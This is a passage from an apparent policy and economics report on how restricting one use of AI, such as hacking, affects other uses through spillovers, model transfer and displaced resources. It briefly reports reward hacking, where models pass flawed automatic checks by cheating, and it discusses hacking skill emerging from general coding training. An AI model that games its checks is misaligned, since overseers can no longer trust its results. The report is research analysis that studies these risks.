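Beraja and his co-authors identified 7,837 Chinese companies that produce facial-recognition AI and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted new products in the register where Chinese companies must record their software. They then compared two groups of companies that had all won a contract with a public security agency. Comparing companies with and without such contracts would have been misleading, because a contract also brings money, prestige and political connections. One group's first public security contracts came from prefectures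 (districts below the level of a province) with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and the other group's came from prefectures with fewer. The study measured how much more the first group's output rose after the contract.

Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-poor ones, an increase of 20.2 per cent on their earlier level. They also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9 per cent. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang attributes the growth in both to "algorithm spillover", meaning that the companies didn't have to choose between the two kinds of customer because one algorithm could serve both.

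Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than those in the other group, but their output had not been growing faster before the contract. The result also held after adjusting for these differences and after excluding contracts from Beijing and Shanghai. A neural network sorted the products by intended customer with a median accuracy of 72 per cent, and government products that it mislabelled as commercial would look like a spillover. Stricter sorting rules left the estimate unchanged, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the entire result.

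The 20 per cent figure covers only the extra data. Companies with data-poor contracts also increased their commercial output after winning them, so ending police contracts altogether might harm commercial customers more than withholding the data would. But the study measures the effect on the winning companies, not on the whole industry. Beraja and his co-authors acknowledge that giving data to selected companies could discourage others from entering the market, in which case the industry gained less than the winners did.

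Police and shops also want almost the same thing from facial recognition, so this spillover is probably among the largest in AI. A general model trained mostly on text from the internet depends much less on any one customer's data, although training on one task can improve it at another. The study does not cover the reverse effect, in which video from shops improves the software that police use. A government that restricted surveillance contracts but left retail systems alone would need to know the size of that effect, because it would determine how much police software kept improving despite the restriction.

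### Defence research

Military uses raise a similar question on a larger scale. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used data on industries in OECD countries and companies in France to study whether government-funded research, much of it for defence, displaces private research or adds to it. Because governments may fund industries that were about to expand anyway, the study relied on changes in defence budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on any industry's prospects.

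A 10 per cent increase in government-funded research in an industry led to about 4.3 per cent more privately funded research there. Productivity rose as well, as did private research in the same industry in other countries.

This is weaker evidence about military AI than it may seem. The extra private research took place in the same industry, and some of it may have been aimed at winning the next defence contract, which would do little for hospitals. The result is also more about the funding than its military purpose. If a government stopped funding military AI and spent the same amount on civilian AI research, private research might rise just as much. The effect of a ban on military uses on private research therefore depends heavily on what the government does with the money.

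### How far the averages apply to AI laboratories

The patent data in these studies end in 2014 or earlier, when AI researchers still published most of their important methods. The leading laboratories have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. A method that a company neither patents nor publishes adds nothing to the measured links between companies or fields, even if others learn of it.

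Secrecy should weaken spillovers between companies, but it does little to weaken spillovers between uses inside one company. When an engineer improves a coding model, the company's medical team can benefit without a published paper, especially if both teams work on the same model. The Chinese companies shared their algorithms between police and shops in this way. Economists' estimates of social returns miss this kind of sharing because they count a benefit as a spillover only when another company gets it. When one developer serves programmers, hospitals and banks, much of what these customers gain from one another's demands counts as part of the developer's private return.

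The four-to-one ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much one use of a general model helps another. It probably exaggerates how much competitors learn from a secretive laboratory, and it leaves out how much work on one of the laboratory's products helps its others. The surveillance study, despite its narrow subject, is the better guide to spillovers within one developer. The patent studies are still relevant to leakage to other developers, if we allow for secrecy.

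That allowance shouldn't be too large, because people carry methods between companies. *Spillovers in Space* (Lychagin, Pinkse and colleagues, 2014) found that US companies benefit from research done near their own, and that where a company's researchers work matters more than where it has its headquarters. Distance may even matter more than how similar the companies' technologies or products are. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, both companies are headquartered in San Francisco, and California's courts generally don't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A member of a disbanded code-breaking team could be working for another developer within weeks, without any patent or paper recording the methods they brought.

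## How abilities develop together inside one model

When two uses of AI share a model, training for one changes the model that serves the other, so progress can spread between them without anyone transferring ideas. Training models to repair software could therefore weaken the hypothetical ban on hacking work by also making those models better at hacking. Test scores show that abilities tend to rise together, but researchers need experiments to determine whether training one ability raises another.

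### Why one training run improves many abilities

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and uses largely the same ones to answer medical and programming questions. Developers first set these parameters in pretraining, the word-prediction stage described earlier, using text that mixes maths lessons, program code and medical articles. They then train the model further on tasks they have chosen, usually through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which it attempts the tasks itself and is rewarded for success.

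A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Some of the steps that become more likely, such as checking an answer before submitting it, also help with many other problems.

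Training on task A helps with task B if both tasks need the parameters to move in similar directions. For a small training step on A,

change in error on B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

where η is the size of the step, and g_A and g_B list how quickly the error on each task rises as each parameter rises. If the product of the two lists is positive, the error on B falls. If it is zero, B doesn't change, and if it is negative, training on A damages B. Nobody can work out the sign for medicine and hacking in advance.

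### The common factor in benchmark scores

An AI model that does well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

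Principal component analysis summarises such correlations. It finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If 12 benchmarks were unrelated, the share would be a twelfth, or about 8 per cent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 82 per cent.

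The real figure is close to the second of these. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard from 6 July 2026 on which 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting for how much it reasons) had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed data from the same testing firm, covering 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent.

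Epoch AI's own data give a lower figure. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) to place models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on a single scale. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the data behind the index explained about half of the variation. The figure is probably lower because Epoch AI included tests involving video, games and using a computer desktop. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

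The idea of a common factor comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human scores. Ilić and Gignac put the figure at about 66 per cent for 591 language models in 2024. Other researchers have found three or eight factors in model scores, but Zhu attributes much of this disagreement to different rules for deciding how many factors to keep.

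Krakauer suggests that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the earlier group contained only eight models and the later group four, so this is weak evidence at most.

### Why correlated scores don't prove transfer

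Suppose a developer buys new maths problems and new coding tasks every year, and there is no transfer between the two, meaning that training on one never improves the other. Over three years its models score 20, 40 and 60 per cent in maths and 30, 50 and 70 per cent in coding. The maths and coding scores are perfectly correlated despite the lack of transfer.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, so developers can only improve performance on all tasks together. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and developers do that work for all of them because customers want models that can do everything. A ban on training models to hack would stop hacking ability from rising in the contingent world, but it would achieve almost nothing in the deep world, because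 any improvement to the model would make it a better hacker.

The common factor partly reflects time, since newer models are better at most things. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the result is also consistent with no fall. The remaining factor could still come from developers' budgets, because richer companies can buy better training data of every kind.

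### Experiments that train one ability and test another

One direct way to test transfer is to train a model on one subject and measure how its performance on others changes. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on maths problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and another to imitate solutions written by a larger model. The table gives the models' scores in per cent.

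| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning on maths | After imitating maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both copies got much better at maths and science, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning also improved at coding. The copy trained by imitation got worse at coding and at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also found that imitation changed the model's internal representations more, which may be why that copy lost other abilities.

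The amount of training data explains at least part of this contrast. Reinforcement learning produces many attempts at each problem, whereas a model trained by imitation often sees only one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, increased the number of solutions used for imitation from about 15,000 to 138,000, to match the number of attempts in reinforcement learning. Imitation then did about as well as reinforcement learning on twelve tests outside maths, and better when the solutions came from a suitable mix of two models. The larger collections contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and models also used these methods on other subjects.

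Some of the measured transfer is probably better test-taking. In the same experiment, reinforcement learning on maths raised the average score outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8 per cent. But the original model scored only 9.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, about what guessing would give. Its rise to 45.7 per cent may largely mean that it learned to give answers in the expected form. On another reasoning test, where it started at 34.7 per cent, it gained only 0.1 percentage points.

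*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) deals with this problem by testing on school maths problems that the original model already answered in the right form. Reinforcement learning on mathematical counterexamples raised the score on these problems from 83 to 88 per cent, while imitation alone did not raise it. The transfer is real, but it is small and between two kinds of maths.

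Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a smaller model, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject, and tested each copy on four subjects. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
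| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's maths almost as much as training on maths problems did, but maths problems did little for its logic. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had included a lot of maths, so practice at almost any kind of reasoning brought this knowledge out. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) offers the same explanation for strong transfer among maths, code and science. If this explanation is right, training on other tasks is most likely to bring out a restricted ability when the pretraining text covers it well, which is one reason to filter that text. Training in one subject can also weaken another. When the model was trained on science and then maths, the maths training lowered its science score by 12.9 points.

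Research on agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, provides evidence closer to hacking. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five simulated environments each, including an online shop and a household. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment where the agents trained, but by only 3.3 to 3.4 points on average in the others. One agent, trained in a grid world that listed the permitted actions at every step, came to depend on the list. Its score in the shop, which had no such list, fell from 28.6 to 10.3 per cent.

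Transfer was much stronger when all the tasks used the same interface. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work at a command line, where it types instructions to a computer. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 32.3 per cent of test tasks from eight fields. Training on all eight raised this to 53.9 per cent. Training on debugging and systems work alone produced more than three quarters of that gain, raising the score to 49.2 per cent. Yao and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly taught the model general habits, such as not repeating a failed command, and that the model already had the specific skills from earlier training.

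In the same experiment, training on four of the eight fields gave an overall score of 53.6 per cent, almost the same as training on all eight. Leaving a field out of this stage of training may therefore do very little harm to performance in the others, at least when those fields have enough tasks of their own.

Factors besides the interface also affect how well skills transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents' skills transfer better from environments that give them more information and demand more complex planning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that how well skills learned by imitation transfer depends on the training procedure, the data and how capable the model was at the start. Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading models, so their percentages are a poor guide to how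 much a leading model would gain.

### How uneven AI progress is

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in September 2026 that AI has no general intelligence factor like the one in humans. In Millidge's view, progress is very uneven because it follows the datasets and practice tasks that laboratories pay for, and training on one subject does little to improve a model's ability in others. Millidge guesses that spending a leading model's entire budget on biology could make it 10 to 100 times as capable in that field, but would be unlikely to make it good at AI research. The argument supports Millidge's proposal to pause only the use of AI to improve AI.

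Differences between developers fit this view. After the common factor, the next largest component in Epoch AI's data mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were good at long tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and if a single ability determined all the scores, Claude's maths should have improved just as much. Epoch AI regards this pattern as weak evidence and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on practice tasks for particular industries. But such spending would make sense even with strong transfer, since direct training is usually the quickest way to improve at a task.

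The pattern lasted into 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), although two recent models came within a point of the maths score predicted from their general ability. Anthropic's work on coding may have improved the models' maths too, or the company may have bought more maths problems. The scores don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show which subject is advancing faster, because the method rescales each subject to match the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

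The experiments support Millidge for some pairs of abilities but not others. Maths training did little for puzzles, and practice in a simulated household did little for online shopping. But maths training improved coding, and debugging practice improved other work at the command line. Transfer therefore seems to weaken as tasks become less alike, so a claim that it is weak in general goes too far. None of these experiments tests the guess about biology. A specialised biology model would probably also need to write programs to analyse data, an important skill it would share with models that do AI research.

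Training models to write software would therefore probably do little to weaken a ban on training them for companionship. It could do much more to weaken a ban on training them to hack, because hackers and programmers work with the same code and tools.

### Where hacking skill came from

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, can find previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers and write programs that exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these skills to general improvements in reasoning and in understanding code, and reports that the company did not train for them specifically. The same improvements also helped the model repair flaws.

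General training could plausibly improve a model's ability to find flaws, which is part of ordinary debugging. Writing an exploit is more specialised, since the attacker has to turn a flaw into a way of controlling the machine. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. If Anthropic's account is right, general training improved even the part of hacking that least resembles everyday programming.

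The small experiment by Yao and colleagues provides independent support. Reinforcement learning on debugging and systems tasks, with no security tasks, raised the model's success rate on security tasks from 21.9 to 46.9 per cent. Training on all eight fields, including security, raised it only to 40.6 per cent. Judging by these percentages, the test probably had just 32 security tasks, of which the model would have solved 7 at first, 15 after the narrower training and 13 after the broader training. The difference between 13 and 15 could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 7 is less likely to be.

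Neither source shows that hacking skill comes from general intelligence alone. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model to hack, but ordinary coding practice includes tracing crashes and correcting memory errors, which teaches much of what an attacker needs to know. A developer could also exclude every task labelled as security and still teach the model a great deal about it. Whether the skill comes from general intelligence or from coding practice, a ban on hacking training would not fully prevent models from acquiring it.

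### Safety research that raises general ability

Policymakers who want to pause work on AI's abilities often want safety research to continue, but safety research can also make models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many safety scores correlated closely with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

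These are also correlations, so they don't show that safety work caused any gain in ability. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to showing this. The first concerns reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop reward models to make AI systems do what people want. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring the answers, improved maths and coding nearly as much as reinforcement learning on maths problems did.

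The second concerns reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task properly, a long-standing worry in safety research. Yao and colleagues found faults in more than 60 per cent of the practice tasks in a public collection, including automatic checks that a model could pass by cheating. They removed the faulty tasks, along with some that were too hard or didn't run, and trained on less than 30 per cent of the original collection. The gains from training were 106 per cent larger on one benchmark and 30 per cent larger on another.

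Safety and ability don't always rise together. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* compared models trained on the same questions and answers, with and without the reasoning steps, and found that learning the steps made models less safe. Ren and colleagues propose that research should count as safety research only if its goals are measurably separate from general capability. Removing faulty practice tasks gives models fewer chances to learn to cheat, but it also makes them more capable, so under that rule it would not qualify for an exemption from a pause.

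## Where researchers, money and computing power go when one line of work is restricted

A ban on one use of AI frees the researchers, money and computing power that were going into it. Some of these resources may move to permitted uses and speed them up, which reduces or even reverses the side effects described so far. Some may go to a developer the ban doesn't cover, perhaps abroad, who continues the restricted work. This is called leakage. The rest leave AI altogether.

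Computing power is the easiest to move, because the chips used to train a hacking model can also train a medical one. Researchers take longer to switch, since a specialist in breaking into computers may know nothing about X-rays. They may also prefer the same job in another country to a new one at home.

### When a restriction speeds up other uses

Suppose a developer has a fixed research budget of $100 million a year and spends $40 million on hacking and $60 million on medicine. If a dollar of hacking research helps medicine as much as 25 cents of medical research, medicine benefits from the equivalent of $70 million of research ($60 million plus a quarter of $40 million).

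A ban on hacking research ends that $10 million spillover but frees $40 million for other work. The effect on medicine depends on how much of that money goes to medical research.

| Share of freed money that moves to medicine | Research benefiting medicine | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | −14% |
| 10% | $64 million | −9% |
| 25% | $70 million | none |
| 50% | $80 million | +14% |
| All | $100 million | +43% |

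The ban speeds up medicine if

share that moves × productivity after moving > value of the lost spillover

where the last two terms compare a dollar of moved money, and a dollar of hacking research, with a dollar of existing medical research. The table assumes that moved money is fully productive. If former hacking researchers are only half as productive in medicine, half of the money has to move for medicine to break even.

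The budget may shrink, however. If customers for hacking tools had been paying for $30 million of it, only $10 million is left to move, and medicine at best breaks even. A ban on a profitable use is therefore more likely to slow related applications than a ban on one that costs a lot and earns little. Automated AI research is closer to the second kind, because it needs a great deal of computing power and brings in little money directly.

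### Directed technical change

Economists use the term "directed technical change" for innovation that shifts between technologies in response to prices, taxes and rules. The best-known model of how policy can cause such a shift is about pollution. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, describe an economy with a clean and a dirty technology and a fixed number of scientists, who each choose one of the two to work on. For each technology,

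yearly improvement = γ × η × s

where s is the share of scientists working on it, η is a scientist's chance of success and γ is the size of the improvement that a success brings.

Scientists go where an invention will earn the most, so larger markets and higher prices for a technology's output attract them. They also build on earlier inventions, which favors the technology that is already ahead. When buyers can easily switch between a dirty technology and a clean one, the dirty technology's larger market and head start keep attracting scientists, and its lead grows.

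A temporary tax or subsidy can reverse this. Suppose the dirty technology is 50 per cent ahead when a government moves every scientist to the clean one, which then improves by 5 per cent a year. The clean technology catches up in a little over eight years. The government can then withdraw the policy, and scientists will keep working on the clean technology because it is now the better one to build on. If the government waits until the gap is 100 per cent, catching up takes about fourteen years. If the two technologies are weaker substitutes, the policy has to be permanent. If they are complements, so that using more of one increases the need for the other, Acemoglu and colleagues find that only an end to long-run growth can prevent an environmental disaster.

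A temporary ban on an AI use could therefore have a lasting effect if a permitted product can take its place. Medical software can't replace hacking tools, but a system that finds and repairs flaws without producing working attacks might. If it became good enough during the ban, security companies might not want the old tools back. But if repair tools work best alongside attack tools that test the repairs, better repair tools would increase demand for the banned attack tools. The model also leaves out the possibility that scientists respond to a ban by emigrating or quitting.

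*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, tests the theory on companies' patents for "dirty" combustion engines and "clean" electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles across 80 countries. Companies that faced 10 per cent higher fuel prices, including tax, produced roughly 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. Because companies had far more dirty patents to begin with, they could still lose more dirty patents than they gained clean ones.

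Companies also tended to stick with the technology they and those around them had already worked on. In the study's simulations, fuel prices had to rise by about 40 per cent for clean technology to overtake dirty technology within about fifteen years. A pause of a few months is therefore unlikely to redirect an industry in this way. But a ban is more abrupt than a fuel tax, and past bans and funding limits are more direct evidence of how researchers respond to restrictions.

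### Limits on stem-cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them involves destroying an embryo. James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells kept growing in a laboratory), but not for creating or studying new ones. States and private donors could still fund any of this work.

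Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 important early papers on these cells. They compared these with papers citing 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field also had its breakthrough in the United States in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. They also compared American and foreign citations in both fields, so that a general shift of science away from the United States would not be mistaken for an effect of the policy.

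American stem-cell research was 51 per cent below its expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant, although the policy remained in force until 2009. The policy was announced in August 2001 and papers take six months to a year to appear, so it could hardly have caused that year's fall. Scientists seem to have held back before they knew what the rule would be, and Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration put funding applications on hold.

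The recovery came mainly from scientists who could find other money or partners. Research at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33 per cent on average and recovered almost fully after 2003. Elsewhere in the country it fell by about 46 per cent and recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State funding came too late to have started the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to pay out research grants, did not do so until December 2005.

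Even scientists with private money had to keep it separate from federal grants, often by setting up a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources away from other things.

Research on animal and adult stem cells, which the policy did not restrict, seems to have gained little from the restriction and may have been harmed by it, though the evidence is weak. If many scientists had moved into this neighbouring field, the gap between it and embryonic research should have been especially wide. The gap was statistically clear only in 2002 and 2003, and the American share of the neighbouring research began to fall in 2003. Many laboratories used both kinds of cell, so a problem with one could disrupt work on the other.

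The lost work didn't clearly move abroad either. Apart from the American shortfall, Furman and colleagues found no significant change in embryonic stem-cell research relative to RNA interference. But they counted citations to early papers, so they would have missed scientists who started an entirely new line of research.

### Wartime secrecy orders

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret, with up to two years in prison for disclosing it. It issued more than 11,000 such orders during the Second World War, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, and cancelled nearly all of them in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compares patents from before and after the war across companies that had different shares of their wartime applications made secret.

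The table shows, in percentage points, how much less likely a company was to patent in a field after the war if all its wartime applications in that field had been secret than if almost none had been. The baseline is the early 1930s.

| Companies | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
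| No contract with the wartime research agency | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Contract with the wartime research agency | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Some companies moved to other fields, and others stopped patenting altogether for a time. Companies with a research contract could sell the government inventions that they couldn't sell to anyone else. Small companies had fewer other projects to turn to. Gross considers it less likely that companies kept inventing without applying for patents, because large companies would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

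Secrecy also held back inventors who had never received a secrecy order. Among inventions by companies without contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to attract later citations than those filed in 1940, which had stayed secret for much longer. (Each group was measured against other patents of the same class and year.) Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public did not show this pattern. The difference came mostly from inventions of the next few years, so other inventors seem to have lost some years of follow-on work but not to have overlooked the secret inventions permanently.

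The secrecy orders kept the technology out of public view. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become more common in books and other patents until 1945. It is unclear how much the orders slowed innovation overall, because the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and Gross found no suitable comparison group for them.

Stem-cell scientists largely recovered while their restriction was still in force, but small companies were still avoiding the affected fields up to fifteen years after the secrecy orders ended. The most likely reason is that the stem-cell policy withdrew one source of money, while a secrecy order stopped a company from selling or even discussing its invention, regardless of who funded it. Returning to an abandoned field is also expensive once the specialists have left. Congress extended invention secrecy into peacetime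 in 1951, which may have discouraged companies further.

### Pauses on risky virus research

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research. The NIH later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS projects were meant to provide laboratory animals for testing treatments. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

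The government therefore decided that nearly half of the projects it had stopped should go ahead, even though the definition named only three kinds of virus. A second pause, which President Donald Trump ordered in May 2025, was much broader, covering work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could make the agent more dangerous in one of several ways and have serious consequences for society. By July the NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might qualify, including studies of tuberculosis. Tuberculosis researchers routinely study how the bacterium comes to resist drugs, because doctors need to know which treatments will fail. A rule about making diseases harder to treat can easily cover such work.

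These counts show how far each definition extended, but they don't measure how much research was lost. They leave out scientists who avoided a subject because they couldn't tell whether the rule applied to it, and the stem-cell figures for 2001 suggest there could be many of them.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early and often-cited paper, estimated that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

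The same economists have since replaced that paper with one that does not find the large effect. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Austrian, French and Spanish users. It covers more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. The share of days on which an Italian user closed an issue (a logged bug or request) fell by about 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4 per cent. Less experienced programmers became more productive, perhaps because they no longer spent time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

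Users also had many ways around the ban. GitHub's own coding assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, still worked, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and use of the anonymous network Tor both jumped within days. The small effect is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government cut off every such tool.

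In a separate study, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore compared the stock-market values of Italian companies during the ban and concluded that it had reduced their productivity, according to Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023). The two findings are compatible because share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, and in April 2023 nobody knew that the ban would end within the month.

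### Moving to other countries and developers

Whether restricted work moves abroad is one of the main disputes about pausing AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that regulation could prevent very rapid AI-driven growth, but would generally need lasting global coordination. The rewards for defying the restrictions are large, and better chips and methods keep making models cheaper to train, so more and more developers would have to comply.

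Companies under restriction have long argued that they would lose business to foreign competitors. American software companies said this about the encryption export controls of the 1990s, and Gross reports that wartime contractors feared foreign companies would reach the world market before them. National Cash Register risked losing its British patent rights because a secrecy order kept it from pursuing an application in Britain.

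Restricted research does not automatically move to other countries. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries committed more to stem-cell research after 2001, but their funding remained well below even the limited American level. Similarly, the United States almost stopped building new nuclear reactors after the 1970s, and other countries did not take over the development of every abandoned design. China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows one that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran in Tennessee in the 1960s. Cheap fossil fuels and public opposition also held nuclear power back, so regulation alone does not explain the slowdown.

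AI research should move between countries more easily than research that needs embryos or reactors, because a researcher can rent computing power abroad and send a finished model across a border as a file. The main obstacle is the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. If a restriction covers only some developers, the displaced work may not need to leave the country, because their staff can join an exempt developer nearby.

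### Which features made the difference

Clear definitions limited the damage to research. The stem-cell rule depended on the date when a laboratory had created its cells, which anyone could check. American research began to recover within about three years of the announcement. The virus rules depended on what an experiment might produce, so officials had to judge each project. A ban on "hacking research" would be closer to the virus rules, because the same model can find a flaw for someone who wants to exploit it or someone who wants to fix it.

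Exemptions help when a definition is too broad, but they come after the work has stopped. A laboratory that waits months for one may lose its staff. An AI developer with plenty of other work could reassign the team at once, and would suffer less from the delay than a small company that did only the restricted work.

Alternative funders and customers reduced side effects in the stem-cell and secrecy cases, but they can also increase leakage. Harvard's donors, for example, protected its scientists by paying for the work the government had declined to support. Private investors already pay for most leading AI research, so withdrawing public money would barely slow it. A restriction on AI would have to forbid the work itself, as a secrecy order did. Of all these cases, the secrecy orders had the longest-lasting side effects.

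The effects of a restriction also depend on how long it lasts and how long people expect it to last. Italy's ban ended before most people had to change their habits. The stem-cell limits lasted long enough for scientists at rich universities to find other money. Secrecy orders lasted up to five years, long enough for small companies to leave a field for good. A pause of a few months on one use of AI should therefore do little lasting harm to related uses if everyone believes it will end on time. If developers expect an extension, they may start to move people and money as though the pause were permanent.

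None of these cases shows what happens when a government restricts one use of a shared AI model. Only Italy's ban applied to a general AI model, and it blocked the whole product. RNA interference made a good comparison group because its methods had little in common with stem-cell research, but an engineer who has trained hacking models can train coding models with mostly the same skills and equipment. Developers also compete hard for researchers and have committed to buying computing power for years ahead. Most displaced resources would therefore probably stay in AI and remain productive there, so other uses would slow down less than the historical cases suggest, and might speed up.

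Leakage is more likely because researchers and chips can move to related work. If hacking work were banned, the researchers who did it would be most useful in software repair, and repair skills carry over to hacking. A developer could therefore obey the ban completely and still use the freed people and chips to build models that are better at hacking.

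## When economists favour restricting some sectors and not others

Side effects and leakage make a targeted restriction less attractive, but it may still be worth having if the restricted use is dangerous enough. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) make the clearest economic argument for such restrictions in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, concluding that a government should hold back a risky new technology longest in the sectors where it could do the most damage. But their model leaves out the spillovers between sectors that make restrictions hard to target.

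### Which sectors should wait

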